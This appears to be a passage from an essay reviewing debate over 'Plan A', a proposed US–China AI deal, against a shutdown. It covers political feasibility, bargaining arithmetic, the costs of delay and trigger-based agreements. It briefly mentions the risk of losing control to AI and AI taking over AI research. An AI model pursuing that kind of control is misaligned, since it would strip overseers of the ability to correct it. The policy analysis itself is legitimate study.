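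Arnold sees little political reason to prefer Plan A to a shutdown. He expects governments to start with easier measures and build momentum, rather than adopt either plan at the outset. By the time they had carried out all of Plan A, a shutdown would take only two or three more steps. He grants that governments may never get as far as Plan A, but he doesn't consider that a reason to prefer it.

Larsen replied that a shutdown is probably a bit harder politically, though he isn't sure. People who dislike technology in general might prefer a shutdown, since Plan A would automate much of the economy before handing control to AIs.

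Another participant thought a shutdown would be simpler but much less likely to succeed, because governments would continue their own projects openly or in secret. Many powerful officials are over 50 and might hope that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. As long as some respected experts considered alignment solvable, these officials could justify the risk to themselves. Someone else replied that most people would refuse even a 5% risk of destroying the world, however much they and their children stood to gain. Neither had much evidence about how officials would choose in private.

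Arnold's argument works well for enforcement, since the same inspectors could enforce a halt. But a halt would become harder politically as Plan A went on. By the mid-2030s, citizens would be receiving large dividends and companies would be earning money from more capable AIs, so both would have much more to lose from a halt than they had in 2029. The easiest time to switch to a moratorium would be the six months at the start of Plan A when nobody may train new models. Governments that wanted a moratorium then could extend the pause, though they would still need to restrict research.

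### Terms that both governments could accept

Plan A's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, somewhat higher than the 3–15% in Lifland's comparison. Kokotajlo had revised his estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare in August 2026. All five authors who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely path.

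There may be no terms that suit both Washington and Beijing. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses a commentator's view that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz thinks that even a wise and cooperative American government couldn't offer equality without getting a lot in return. Alexander is more hopeful about China because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie, though the United States might refuse for the same reason.

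A deal is easier to reach when both governments fear the race. Suppose everything at stake is worth 100 points, and a catastrophe would leave both sides with nothing. Both governments expect that if the race doesn't end in catastrophe, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%. If the race has a 50% chance of catastrophe, the United States can expect 40 points from it and China 10. A deal with a 20% chance of catastrophe leaves an expected 80 points to divide, which is 30 more than the race. If the governments instead put the risk at 5% for the race and 4% for the deal, the United States expects 76 points from racing and China 19, while the deal leaves 96 to divide. The deal then adds only one point, and even a little overconfidence about winning on either side would cancel that gain.

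A frightening incident could therefore make a deal possible suddenly. Mowshowitz gives the example of Covid, when governments closed businesses and paid out trillions of dollars, measures that would have seemed absurd a few months earlier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that cooperation on AI might resemble the American–Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries constantly coordinated their plans even though Soviet spies were trying to steal atomic bomb secrets. But enemies had already attacked both countries by then, whereas many officials still doubt that AI is dangerous.

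Fear of AI might also lead a government to take over AI companies instead of negotiating. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that a candidate facing angry voters might propose a takeover, which is easier to explain than a treaty with China. The reader thought the scenario omitted this option, but Plan B comes close, since it merges the main companies' work into one project under the president's control.

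### What delay costs

Waiting lowers the risk from AI, but the risk from the other dangers that Alexander mentions in *Introducing Plan A*, such as nuclear war, builds up over time. Eventually, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, that this chance halves with every ten years of preparation, and that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers. Waiting is then worthwhile for about 48 years if those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and for about 25 years if they carry a 0.5% risk. These inputs are also invented, but both answers are within the few decades that Alexander would allow.

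A deal would reduce some of this harm because people waiting for superintelligence could use AI as capable as top human experts to develop vaccines and other defences, whereas a moratorium would leave them with existing AIs. Both would also postpone any cure for ageing that superintelligence might discover, and about 60 million people die each year. A 70-year-old and a 7-year-old might reasonably want delays of different lengths.

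If superintelligence isn't close, an agreement would burden people without protecting them much. Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is close and suggests that the two camps agree in advance on triggers such as unemployment above 25% or a terrible pandemic. If enough of these happened within a set time, sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. They could accept this now because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Naam, who considers Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, says evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control would change his mind.

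Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines in AI. Unemployment could also be a late trigger. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so AI could take over AI research while unemployment was still low. A trigger based on how much AI research is automated would give an earlier warning, but governments would need a reliable way to measure that.
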